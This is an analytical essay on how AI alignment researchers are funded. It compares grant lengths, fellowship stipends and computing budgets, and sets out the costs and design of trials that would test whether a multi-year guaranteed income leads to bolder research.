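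About $2.8 million of the LTFF's remaining money is going to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors can share the cost of a grant. Its organisers expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million and planned another about every three months. Individuals can apply there. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) announced a smaller July 2026 round, which was also open to individuals and asked recipients for brief public updates every quarter. None of these funders has routinely offered independent researchers three years of support.

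### Six months or a year at a time

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed record of what the LTFF paid for. In the sixteen months from January 2022, the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. It accepted half of the applications that passed a quick initial screening. The table summarises the listed grants that paid one person for six months or a year of technical AI safety research or study.

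| Length | Grants | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 23 | $28,875 | $4,524 to $70,000 |
| One year | 15 | $96,000 | $7,645 to $220,000 |

The typical six-month grant paid at a rate of about $58,000 a year. The one-year grants paid more per month, perhaps because more of them went to people with long track records or high living costs. Only six of the listed grants supported someone's work for a stated period of more than a year. Two of those were for doctoral research, and the longest lasted 25 months.

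A researcher who had just won a one-year grant would have needed two renewals to work for three continuous years. If each renewal had the same odds as an ordinary application, the chance of getting both would have been 25%. Existing grantees probably had better odds, but these also changed for reasons unrelated to their research. The fund had less money at the end of 2022 and raised its standard. Bergal and colleagues calculate that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year. The fund then put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the new standard. One of its grantees wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that within a month or two the field had gone from having too few promising projects to having too little money.

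A shortage of money can make researchers more or less cautious, depending on which renewals the funder cuts. In the earlier example, a funder renews safe work with probability 0.9 and bold work with probability 0.5, so the penalty for choosing the bold project is 0.55. If the funder cancels 28% of renewals at random, the probabilities fall to 0.65 and 0.36, and the penalty shrinks to 0.40 because safe work offers less protection than before. If the funder instead drops the projects it was least sure about, the probabilities might fall to 0.85 and 0.25, and the penalty would rise to 0.83. The LTFF raised its standard, so the second case is closer to what happened, provided that its managers had more doubts about bold work than about safe work.

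The Long-Term Future Fund later published disguised versions of grants that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. They include $60,000 for six months of independent AI safety research and $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting AI behaviour, the only three-year grant among them. A funder may be more comfortable making such a long commitment to a student, whose supervisor and university can check on progress.

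### Fellowships and company grants

Many people now enter the field through fellowships, which pay a stipend and provide a mentor for a few months. The table is based mainly on Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). The figures for Anthropic's programme come from the company itself.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Equivalent for a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | $1,250 a week, plus housing or help with it | $65,000 |
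| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000 | £60,000 |
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | $8,400 a month | $101,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | $200,000 |
| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | a salary | $155,000 to $285,000 |

The short programmes leave little room for a project that may produce nothing. Anthropic asks fellows to work on an empirical project that fits the company's research priorities and to aim for a public output, such as a paper. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. OpenAI's fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that fellows get a monthly stipend, computing resources and a mentor. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, the company prefers technical work with an empirical basis. Neither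 programme would suit a theorist who needs eighteen months to find out whether an idea makes sense.

Fellows often choose from topics that somebody else has proposed. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg, who had spent several years looking for short research posts, describes reading through one mentor's projects after another. Larkin cites an estimate that selective full-time programmes accept 3 to 10% of applicants, and Anthropic about 1.6%. This competition gives applicants good reason to prefer topics that a mentor already finds promising.

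The MATS Residency comes closest to the proposal. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, employs up to 30 residents a year to pursue their own long-term, highly independent research plans. It judges applicants on the quality of their work rather than their titles. Residents spend at least a third of their time in a MATS office and have access to advisers from AI companies and government institutes, and to computing power with no fixed limit. If residents turn out to do unusually bold work, the effect of their salary will be as hard to isolate as it was for the Howard Hughes investigators. The residency also pays several times what a modest income scheme would.

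A generous short stipend can work like the guarantee if the recipient saves enough of it. An Anthropic fellow receives about $67,000 over four months. A fellow who can live on $40,000 a year would have about $53,000 left before tax, enough for another sixteen months of work on any topic without reporting to anyone. The savings would run out sooner for someone who pays rent in Berkeley or London, where the fellows' shared offices are, or who supports a family.

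Some support for alignment research does not cover living costs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the AI company's model-training service. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* gives doctoral students $7,000 a year for computing and conferences but no longer pays tuition or living stipends. Students must apply each year to extend the fellowship, and their research must stay within the foundation's field to qualify.

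The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has organised much larger grants with a group of companies, charities and other governments. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of around £450,000, with individual grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The money can pay for people's time as well as computing. However, UK AISI says its 800 or more applications came from 466 institutions, so most of the money probably went to researchers who already had an employer. The programme is closed, and UK AISI was unlikely to run a similar one in 2026.

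OpenAI contributed to that round for reasons that resemble the case for bold bets. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the field needs exploratory and theoretical work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working, and that AI companies have no special advantage in many areas of such work. "Independent" here means outside the leading companies, so it includes university professors. OpenAI thus supports speculative work through a fund that gives large project grants, while its own fellowship, which pays individuals directly, favours empirical work.

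### Independent pay and company pay

The LTFF usually aimed to pay people, especially those without a track record, about 70% of what they would earn in industry. Bergal and colleagues explain that the fund wanted to let people do useful work without huge sacrifices, while discouraging applicants who were only after the money. Grantees received no health insurance, office or other staff benefits. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more than employees to cover such costs. At the midpoint of that range, the median one-year grant of $96,000 was comparable to a salary of about $74,000.

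In 2023 the fund's managers believed that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI company. Most grantees probably could not. If the fund had followed its 70% rule exactly, the median six-month grant would imply industry pay of about $82,000 a year, and the median one-year grant about $137,000. Some grants were for part-time work or for people in cheaper countries, so these figures are only a rough guide.

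By 2026, even beginners could earn high pay for short-term work at an AI company. Anthropic's fellowship pays at a yearly rate of $200,000, about three and a half times the rate of the typical six-month LTFF grant. Applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 do not need a doctorate, prior machine-learning experience or published research, according to an advertisement from the careers service at USC Viterbi, an engineering school.

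The effect of a guaranteed income depends on these alternatives. The researcher in the earlier example falls from $60,000 to $15,000 if a grant ends. A researcher who could take a $200,000 job would earn more after losing a grant, so a $40,000 guarantee would not relieve any fear of poverty. That researcher risks losing the freedom to choose a topic.

But such jobs are hard to get. Thomas Larsen, another LTFF manager, recommended $50,000 for six months of independent work by Joseph Bloom, who studied the internal workings of AI models. Larsen thought Bloom would probably be more productive in an organisation and encouraged Bloom to apply to several, but thought competition was so strong that none might make an offer. A guaranteed income should matter more to a researcher who may not find a job, or to a theorist whose subject no company wants to pay for.

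### The debate over longer grants

The researcher Ryan Carey proposed grants of two to five years in *Should we fund people for more years at a time?*, arguing that people with strong records were still applying every year, including some who had never been refused. Longer grants would save applicants and evaluators time, but Carey thought the greatest benefit would be career security, especially for people raising children. Grantmakers might overlook this because most of them have fairly permanent jobs.

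Carey also thought that security could cost funders less than higher pay. If a funder already has a 95% chance of renewing a $60,000-a-year grant each year, guaranteeing two more years raises its expected spending by only about $9,000. For a researcher with a 50% chance of renewal, the same guarantee adds $75,000. A guarantee therefore costs least for researchers who are almost certain to be renewed, and they have the least reason to fear losing their funding. If bold work lowers the chance of renewal, a guarantee costs more for the researchers whose choices it might change.

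The participant who suggested a multi-year basic income argued mathematically that having to explain one's work to funders limits which valuable projects a researcher can pursue. Suppose a researcher wants a project in the top tenth for value, and a funder will pay only for projects in the top tenth for ease of explanation. If the two qualities are unrelated, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of projects qualify. Out of 200 ideas, 20 are valuable enough, but 18 of those are too hard to explain. A basic income would let the researcher choose from all 20.

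The benefit is smaller if good ideas are usually easier to explain, because the funder's filter then excludes fewer of them. The participant thought the relationship might sometimes be the reverse, because easily explained projects can often attract commercial money. The calculation also assumes that researchers can tell which of their own ideas are valuable. If they can't, removing the need to convince a funder removes a useful check.

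Funders' budgets make it hard to offer longer grants. One participant said that the LTFF and Manifund, a platform that distributes charitable grants, mostly raise money to spend within a year, and that donors complain if they hold on to it for longer. Another said that a programme for community organisers briefly offered two-year renewals but stopped because its own funding was uncertain. A former grantee answered the objection that long grants leave less money for newcomers by saying that short grants also exclude promising people, such as parents and people with large mortgages. This participant suggested longer grants that either side could end with some notice.

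Nobody in the discussion offered figures on whether alignment researchers are more productive with longer grants. One participant objected that longer grants discourage exploration. If people have to reapply every year, proposing a new project takes about as much paperwork as continuing the old one, whereas a three-year grant makes it easier to stay with the old project even when something better comes along. The participant had noticed that having any grant at all made them less likely to change what they were doing. An income tied to a person instead of a project would avoid much of this problem, and some grantees already change projects or return money midway.

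Another participant's alternative was a monthly grant that continues by default. If a funder has a 2% chance of ending such a grant each month, the researcher has a 78% chance of still having it after a year and a 48% chance after three years. A one-year grant with a 70% chance of each renewal gives a 49% chance of three unbroken years, so over that period the two are about equally secure. The monthly grant requires no applications, but it can end at any time.

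Monthly grants could make researchers bolder or more cautious, depending on how the funder reacts to a month without progress. If a bad month makes the grant more likely to end, researchers have even less time for an uncertain project than those on annual grants. A funder who understands the work could overlook a bad month. One participant would have been happy with monthly grants but noted that they rely on good grantmakers, who are already in short supply.

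Earlier warning might provide some of the same security at less cost. One safety researcher in the discussion said they could tolerate a lot of variation in income with at least six months' notice. Another participant suggested that an organisation receiving $1 million for one year should automatically receive $200,000 for the next, so that it could wind down slowly. The same proportion of a $60,000 income would be only $12,000, enough to cover a few months of living costs while the researcher looked for other work.

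### Grantees who paused or left

Funding problems had already interrupted some participants' work. The researcher who wanted earlier warning had misunderstood how much money was available, applied late and been turned down. They had to stop safety research for a while, though they were not at risk of going hungry or losing their home. The participant who defended longer grants had moved away from grant-funded work largely because it was insecure, and had often heard other grantees complain about this. This participant wrote that even two-year grants would be a huge improvement.

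The former researcher who wrote *I'm leaving AI alignment* also had intermittent funding. They spent four years trying to enter the field and were funded for nine months of that time, between January 2019 and January 2020, thanks to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They did not blame anyone else for the outcome and urged others to stay in the field.

These accounts are fairly good evidence that short funding interrupts research and drives some people away. They are weaker evidence about boldness, because none of the three people describes dropping a risky idea for a safer one to win a renewal. The closest account in the discussion is from the participant who planned a one-year grant to have something to show after six months. That affects the timing of the work and probably rules out some slow projects, but a risky project can also produce interesting early results.

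EA Funds points out that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose a doctorate or a secure job that does less good. Choosing a safer career may or may not lead to more cautious research. A doctoral student with four years of funding might even have more freedom to try an unusual idea than an independent researcher with six months of funding.

No known survey has asked independent alignment researchers whether they chose a topic mainly because it would help them win the next grant. The forum accounts can't show how common this is, because people with a complaint are more likely to join the discussion. Current grantees may also hesitate to admit in front of their funders that they avoid risky projects, and researchers who left the field long ago may never have seen the discussion.

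### Careers built on short and long grants

In April 2023, the LTFF awarded Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of her pay for two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, paid the other half. Kosoy is trying to use the theory of how machines learn to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and their alignment. The work is so technical that Habryka, who assessed the grant for Bergal and colleagues, had not found anyone else who could explain it to him simply. He relied mainly on other people's recommendations and on her contributions to online discussions.

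Kosoy had a secure income for two years and an ambitious theoretical project, as the proposal would predict. But the 2023 grant cannot have led her to choose the project, because the fund had already given her a similar sum for it in 2020. Her years of serious work on an unusual idea may well have persuaded two funders to commit for longer instead. Nobody can observe what she would have done without the guarantee. She might have continued the project, taken a job or moved to an easier problem.

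Two months earlier, the fund had given Tamsin Leake $30,000 for six months of independent work on formal alignment and agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Leake's subject was about as unusual as Kosoy's, but the funding was guaranteed for only a quarter as long, so at least one person was willing to make a bold bet without a long guarantee. In the terms used earlier, Leake may have had a *b* above 0.55, a personal reason for the bold project strong enough to outweigh the financial penalty. The grant record does not show whether Leake also had savings or relatives who could help, which would have reduced that penalty.

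Zhengbo Xiang's grant was closer to a modest secure income. It provided $30,000 over 18 months, or $20,000 a year, to study and to develop a research plan on corrigibility, the property of a system that accepts correction. The total was the same as Leake's, but it covered three times as long. American professors would give up about $50,000 for one more year of a grant, and at that rate such a trade would make no sense, but someone who lives cheaply may value the time more than the money.

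John Wentworth did conceptual work on short grants for several years. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *December 2021* (2021) recommended a $50,000 grant from a private donor for his alignment research. In September 2022 the fund awarded him $180,000 for another year, to apply the hypothesis that very different minds would arrive at many of the same concepts. A researcher can have a long career through repeated renewals, but only learns afterwards how secure it was.

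Alexander Turner's grants are more informative about how a funder treats an unpopular idea. The fund gave Turner about $30,000 in each of 2020, 2021 and 2022, starting with work on why AI systems might seek power. It then approved $220,000 for a year of research on topics including how training shapes a system's motives. Habryka strongly disagreed with the directions Turner chose, but considered these grants among the fund's best in recent years. He thought it was more important to reward research that proved him partly wrong about a direction than research whose effects he could already predict.

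Turner changed subject between grants and a sceptical funder still renewed the funding, so unusual work evidently doesn't always carry a large penalty. However, Turner had produced high-quality results each time. If the early work had failed completely, even a tolerant evaluator would have had little to judge it by.

All five of these people applied for funding and got it. Someone who wanted to work on agent foundations might choose an empirical fellowship instead because they expected no funder to support that work for long enough. Public records would show that person only as an empirical researcher.

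## What a multi-year income scheme would cost, and how to test it

Grant records show only what people chose under the terms funders offered. To find out what alignment researchers would do with more income security, someone has to offer it to some of them, and the terms of the offer could determine the result. Paying one researcher $60,000 a year for three years would cost $180,000, more than EA Funds expects to spend on most grants from its new fund.

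### Length and amount

A guarantee has to last long enough to cover the project and the search for the next income. In the earlier example, an untried method needed two and a half years to overtake the known one, and American basic income recipients began looking harder for work in the final year of their payments. Three years is therefore close to the minimum for a project that is slow to show results.

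Tapering the payments would soften the drop in income when the funding ends, at no extra cost. A funder could pay $60,000 in each of the first two years, $40,000 in the third and $20,000 in the fourth, which also comes to $180,000. A researcher who found no new grant for the fourth year would have $35,000, including $15,000 from odd jobs. If the payments stop for anyone who wins a new $60,000 grant, the penalty for choosing a bold project falls from 0.55 to 0.4 × ln(60,000/35,000) = 0.22. But the third year would be leaner, and people with children or debts may not manage.

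A smaller stipend would stretch the budget further, and in theory a $40,000 floor already removes 70% of the penalty. But MATS will pay its winter 2027 fellows $6,400 a month, equivalent to about $77,000 a year, and cover their housing and meals. A $40,000 stipend would so mostly attract people who live cheaply, have few other offers or care a lot about freedom. Those who care most about freedom would probably make bold bets anyway. The work of the American inventors who lost housing wealth suffered even though they still had salaries, which is another reason not to pay too little.

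### Who qualifies and what else they may earn

A secure income should make the most difference to people with few savings and poor prospects of a well-paid job. Ryan Carey's argument for longer grants implies that it costs a funder least when it goes to people who would have won every renewal anyway. A funder that wants to change researchers' behaviour therefore has to support the first group, which costs more.

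The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) does nearly the opposite in its 1000 Ideas programme, which funds speculative basic research. According to *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), applicants must already hold at least a half-time post that the grant does not pay for. An independent alignment researcher therefore could not apply. The fund reasons that people in secure positions can cope with a failure, and for the same reason it does not let the grants pay for doctoral students. It evidently shares the belief that people need security before they can risk failure, though the rule is based on judgement rather than a finding.

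Researchers should probably be free to earn other money, as the Irish artists were. If the stipend shrank by a dollar for every dollar earned, somebody who took on $20,000 of contract work would be no better off financially. They would probably turn the work down, and lose a contact who might offer them a job when the stipend ended. Too much contract work would leave too little time for research, but a limit of one day a week would prevent that.

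### Reviews and colleagues

The alignment researcher Dan Braun wishes the median AI safety researcher were much more ambitious, and thinks jobs and funding are biased against ambition. He finds ambitious proposals very hard to evaluate because they typically lack good short-term milestones, though funders support some. A twelve-month review based on results would have the same difficulty, and would count against the projects the income was supposed to make possible.

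Without reviews, researchers could stop working and still be paid. A compromise is to ask only whether the researcher is still working, and to stop the payments only if they aren't. The researcher could show notes, failed proofs or abandoned code as evidence. Telling researchers in advance that failure is tolerated also seems to matter. In *Funding high-risk research* (Vingre), the evaluator of the Austrian programme reports that researchers felt less need to make a speculative idea look safe on paper than in ordinary applications.

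Colleagues can give researchers the prompt feedback needed in Manso's model without having any power over their pay. This feedback should help newcomers from other disciplines most. MATS gives its fellows an office, a cohort and a research manager, and an income scheme could pay for desks in a similar place. In a trial, both groups would need the same access to colleagues, because otherwise the effect of having colleagues could not be separated from the effect of the income.

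### Three offers for the same money

Suppose a funder has $1.8 million and pays people $5,000 a month for as long as it supports them. It could guarantee three years. It could instead make one-year grants with a 70% chance of each renewal, and promise six months' pay to anyone whose renewal it refuses. Or it could pay month by month, with a 2% chance of stopping each month. The expected cost of the one-year grant with severance, over three years, is

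$60,000 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49) + $30,000 × 0.51 = $146,700

The table compares the offers.

| | Three-year stipend | One-year grant with severance | Monthly grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per person | $180,000 | $147,000 | $129,000 |
| People the budget supports | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Pay that is certain at the start | 36 months | 18 months | 1 month |
| Chance of three unbroken years | 100% | 49% | 48% |

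A theorist could start an eighteen-month project under either the stipend or the severance. Severance would give a researcher whose renewal fails $30,000 over the next year, on top of $15,000 from odd jobs, and would lower that year's penalty for boldness from 0.55 to 0.12. In the lemonade-stand laboratory experiment, severance reversed about a third of the fall in exploration caused by the threat of dismissal, which gives this option some support. To avoid rewarding people who were leaving anyway, the funder could pay the severance monthly and stop when a new job begins.

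The monthly grant reaches the most people, but if a stalled project raises the monthly risk of losing it from 2% to 4%, the chance of still having it after eighteen months falls from 70% to 48%. More than 80% of MATS fellows who apply for a further 6 to 12 months get them, which is already close to renewal by default. Severance looks like the best value of the three if most bold projects show their worth within eighteen months, but slower projects need the stipend.

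### Research plans that AI overtakes

Rapid AI progress makes any three-year plan doubtful. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem, in May 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. A mathematician awarded a three-year grant in April to work on either problem would have needed a new plan by the summer.

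Some alignment research is changing just as fast. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods, which covered seven of the ten problems. The agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because they could test and revise their ideas and the humans could not, but the result should still worry a researcher planning two years of such work.

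The risk that AI makes a project obsolete is a reason to fund the researcher rather than the project. Suppose that risk is 30% a year. A three-year grant tied to the project then buys an expected 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19 useful years and wastes about $49,000. If the grant follows the researcher instead, and two out of three researchers whose projects become obsolete find equally useful work, the yearly risk that the grant stops funding useful work falls to 10%. It then buys an expected 2.71 useful years and wastes about $17,000.

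A funder may want to move its money when the field changes, which also favours shorter commitments. A guarantee with twelve months' notice would limit the loss on any one person to $60,000. But a funder that can end support by calling a line of work obsolete could also do this to work it dislikes, and researchers would know that. They would have less to fear if the funder could give notice only when closing the whole scheme.

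The forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that slow research keeps its value even if powerful AI arrives soon, because people could hand an unfinished research agenda to AI systems that do research later. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more heavily on the AI's own judgement of what to study. This is a good reason not to abandon slow theoretical work, but a half-finished theory may help only a little, and the same person could have spent the time making current systems safer.

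### Computing budgets

An income may also be the wrong thing to provide if researchers mainly lack computing power. Training programmes now budget about as much for a fellow's computing as for living costs, or more. The figures below come from MATS's announcements for summer 2026, autumn 2026 and winter 2027, and from Anthropic.

| Programme | Stipend per month | Computing per month |
|---|---|---|
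| MATS, summer 2026 | about $5,400 | about $4,300 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical work | $6,400 | up to $16,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | about $16,700 | about $15,000 |

Within a year, the largest computing budget at MATS rose from less than the stipend to two and a half times the stipend. At $16,000 a month, three years of computing would cost $576,000, more than three times the income the scheme would pay.

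AI agents are cheap by the hour, but one person can run many of them. Chen and colleagues put an agent's cost at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 excludes the specialised chip each agent used to train its models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a fuller cost in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They spent about $18,000, or $22 an hour, to have nine agents work for a total of 800 hours on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. A researcher who ran one such experiment a month would spend $216,000 a year, 3.6 times a $60,000 stipend.

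Wen and colleagues argue that handing well-defined problems to agents would free people for "the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* provides some evidence for this division of labour. It reports that the agents mostly settled on methods the literature already favoured, and that 98% of their proposals for reducing flattery used the same published technique. However, Chen and colleagues made the agents more original by accepting only methods that an AI judge rated as novel. The winning method against flattery then scored 64 for novelty, up from 39, while the human ideas scored 36.

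So people may have no lasting advantage in originality on problems with a clear score, and are more likely to have one on problems that nobody yet knows how to score, such as what it would mean for a system to accept correction. Much of that work needs little computing, and living costs are its main expense. An empirical researcher with a stipend and no computing budget would be more like the American basic income recipients who had a business idea but no money for equipment.

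### Funders that already use lotteries

A fair test needs a lottery, and several research funders already hold one. They usually have experts remove the weak applications, then draw the winners from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing this in 2013, and *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) compared its winners with its losers. Over an average of 3.8 years, the winners published 5% fewer papers. But the study had only 88 researchers, so the plausible effects of funding ranged from 33% fewer papers to 39% more.

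The British Academy has used a lottery for its small research grants since 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended* reports that applications rose by about 70%, that about 60% of applicants pass the quality threshold, and that more than 40 of the award holders are independent researchers. So a lottery for people without an employer is practical. It may also change who applies. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, found that the rise in applications was disproportionately large among Asian and British Asian researchers.

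Austria's programme is the most relevant to bold bets. Applicants are anonymous, an international jury picks the proposals worth funding, and a lottery decides between some of them. Winners get up to €175,000 for two years. Between a fifth and a quarter of winners said their original approach had failed, and most had no trouble publishing something anyway. Vingre and colleagues also found that citations to the winners' work varied more than citations to work under the fund's ordinary grants, with a standard deviation of 3.01 compared with 2.45.

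Vingre and colleagues attribute the wider spread to the programme's funding conditions, because the difference between the rejected applicants to the two schemes was not statistically significant. But that difference was nearly as large (2.97 against 2.52), so the programme may attract people whose results already vary widely. The evaluation also found that winners' work became more novel after the award than that of unsuccessful applicants, though the jury may have picked people who were about to change direction. Too few proposals reached the lottery for a comparison of its winners and losers to show whether the funding or the selection of applicants explains these results.

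### A trial with 320 researchers

A trial of a secure income could follow the same pattern. Experts would remove applicants who could not do the research, and a lottery would choose half of the rest to receive $60,000 a year for three years. The others could still apply for grants elsewhere and would receive a fee for taking part. The fee should be generous, because in Ireland about 29% of the artists whom the department invited into the control group refused.

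Six and eighteen months later, everyone would describe the project they were actually working on. Experienced researchers would rate each description for risk and originality without knowing who had received the income. Only these raters should see the descriptions, because people writing for a possible funder may disguise the risk. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) warn in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* that risk is subjective and needs trained raters, and that the people running a trial must decide in advance which outcome they will measure.

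If a share *p*₁ of projects is bold without the income and *p*₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rise in the share of bold projects | People per group | Cost of the paid group |
|---|---|---|
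| 30% to 45% | 160 | $29 million |
| 30% to 35% | 1,370 | $247 million |
| 30% to 32% | 8,400 | $1.5 billion |

The cheapest of these trials would cost $29 million, compared with just under $35 million for all the grants the Long-Term Future Fund ever made. A rise of 15 points would also be a large effect. In the survey of American professors, tripling the length of a grant raised interest in risk by only about 5 points among those with tenure. But EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that fortunes from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. If the lower figure is right, $29 million is less than a thousandth of one year's new giving.

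Finding enough people may be harder than finding the money. The grants the Long-Term Future Fund published for a sixteen-month period include only 38 that paid one person for six months or a year of technical safety work or study. A three-year offer would attract many more applicants, including some of the 631 people who have been through MATS, but 320 qualified researchers who want to work independently is still a lot to find.

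The trial would need even more people if the judges made mistakes. Suppose they recognise 80% of the bold projects and wrongly label 20% of the others as bold. A true rise from 30% to 45% would then look like a rise from 38% to 47%, and detecting it would take about 470 people per group. Researchers leaving for company jobs would also increase the number needed. If a quarter of each group leave and the income has no effect on what they do afterwards, the trial needs about 280 people per group even with perfect judges. Excluding these researchers from the analysis would be worse, because the income may affect who leaves.

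The trial could be made cheaper by comparing the judges' full scores, which hold more information than a split into bold and ordinary projects. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of bold projects corresponds to a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, which takes about 100 people per group to detect. A larger control group would also help, since its members cost little. With three control members for each recipient, 111 recipients would be enough even if projects were still sorted into bold and ordinary, and would cost $20 million.

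Waiting for discoveries would take far longer than rating projects. Stafford and colleagues outlined a trial of funding lotteries for British medical research, designed to detect a shift of the same 0.4 standard deviations in benefits to patients. It would need 264 funded studies, more than seven years to allocate the grants, and about seventeen years before the final results. A trial of alignment researchers could show within two years which projects they chose, but it would not show whether the bolder projects were worthwhile.

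### Cheaper tests

A funder that already supports independent researchers could vary only the length of its grants. Every grantee would get one year of funding, and a lottery would guarantee half of them two more. If the others have a 50% chance of each renewal, the guarantee adds $75,000 per person to expected spending, or $12 million for 160 people. At a 70% chance, it adds less than $8 million. The funder would expect to spend the rest of the cost of the two extra years on renewals anyway. This design also tests the effect of income security more directly, because both groups have an income at first and differ mainly in how long they can count on it.

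Asking applicants what they would do would cost even less. A funder could randomly assign half of 320 applicants to plan for one year of income and the other half to plan for three, then have three judges rate how bold each person's proposed first project is, with the timetable removed. Paying each applicant $500 and each judge $150 per plan for an hour's work would cost about $300,000. Each applicant should see only one offer, because people who saw both might make their three-year plan look bolder in the hope of getting longer grants.

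Plans are easy to write, so the funder could give applicants more reason to take the question seriously by giving one in twenty the income they had planned for. The eight three-year stipends and eight one-year grants would cost $1.9 million. Applicants might still propose bold projects and then do safer ones. But if planning for three years of income did not lead them to propose bolder projects, there would be little reason to spend $29 million testing whether they would carry such projects out.
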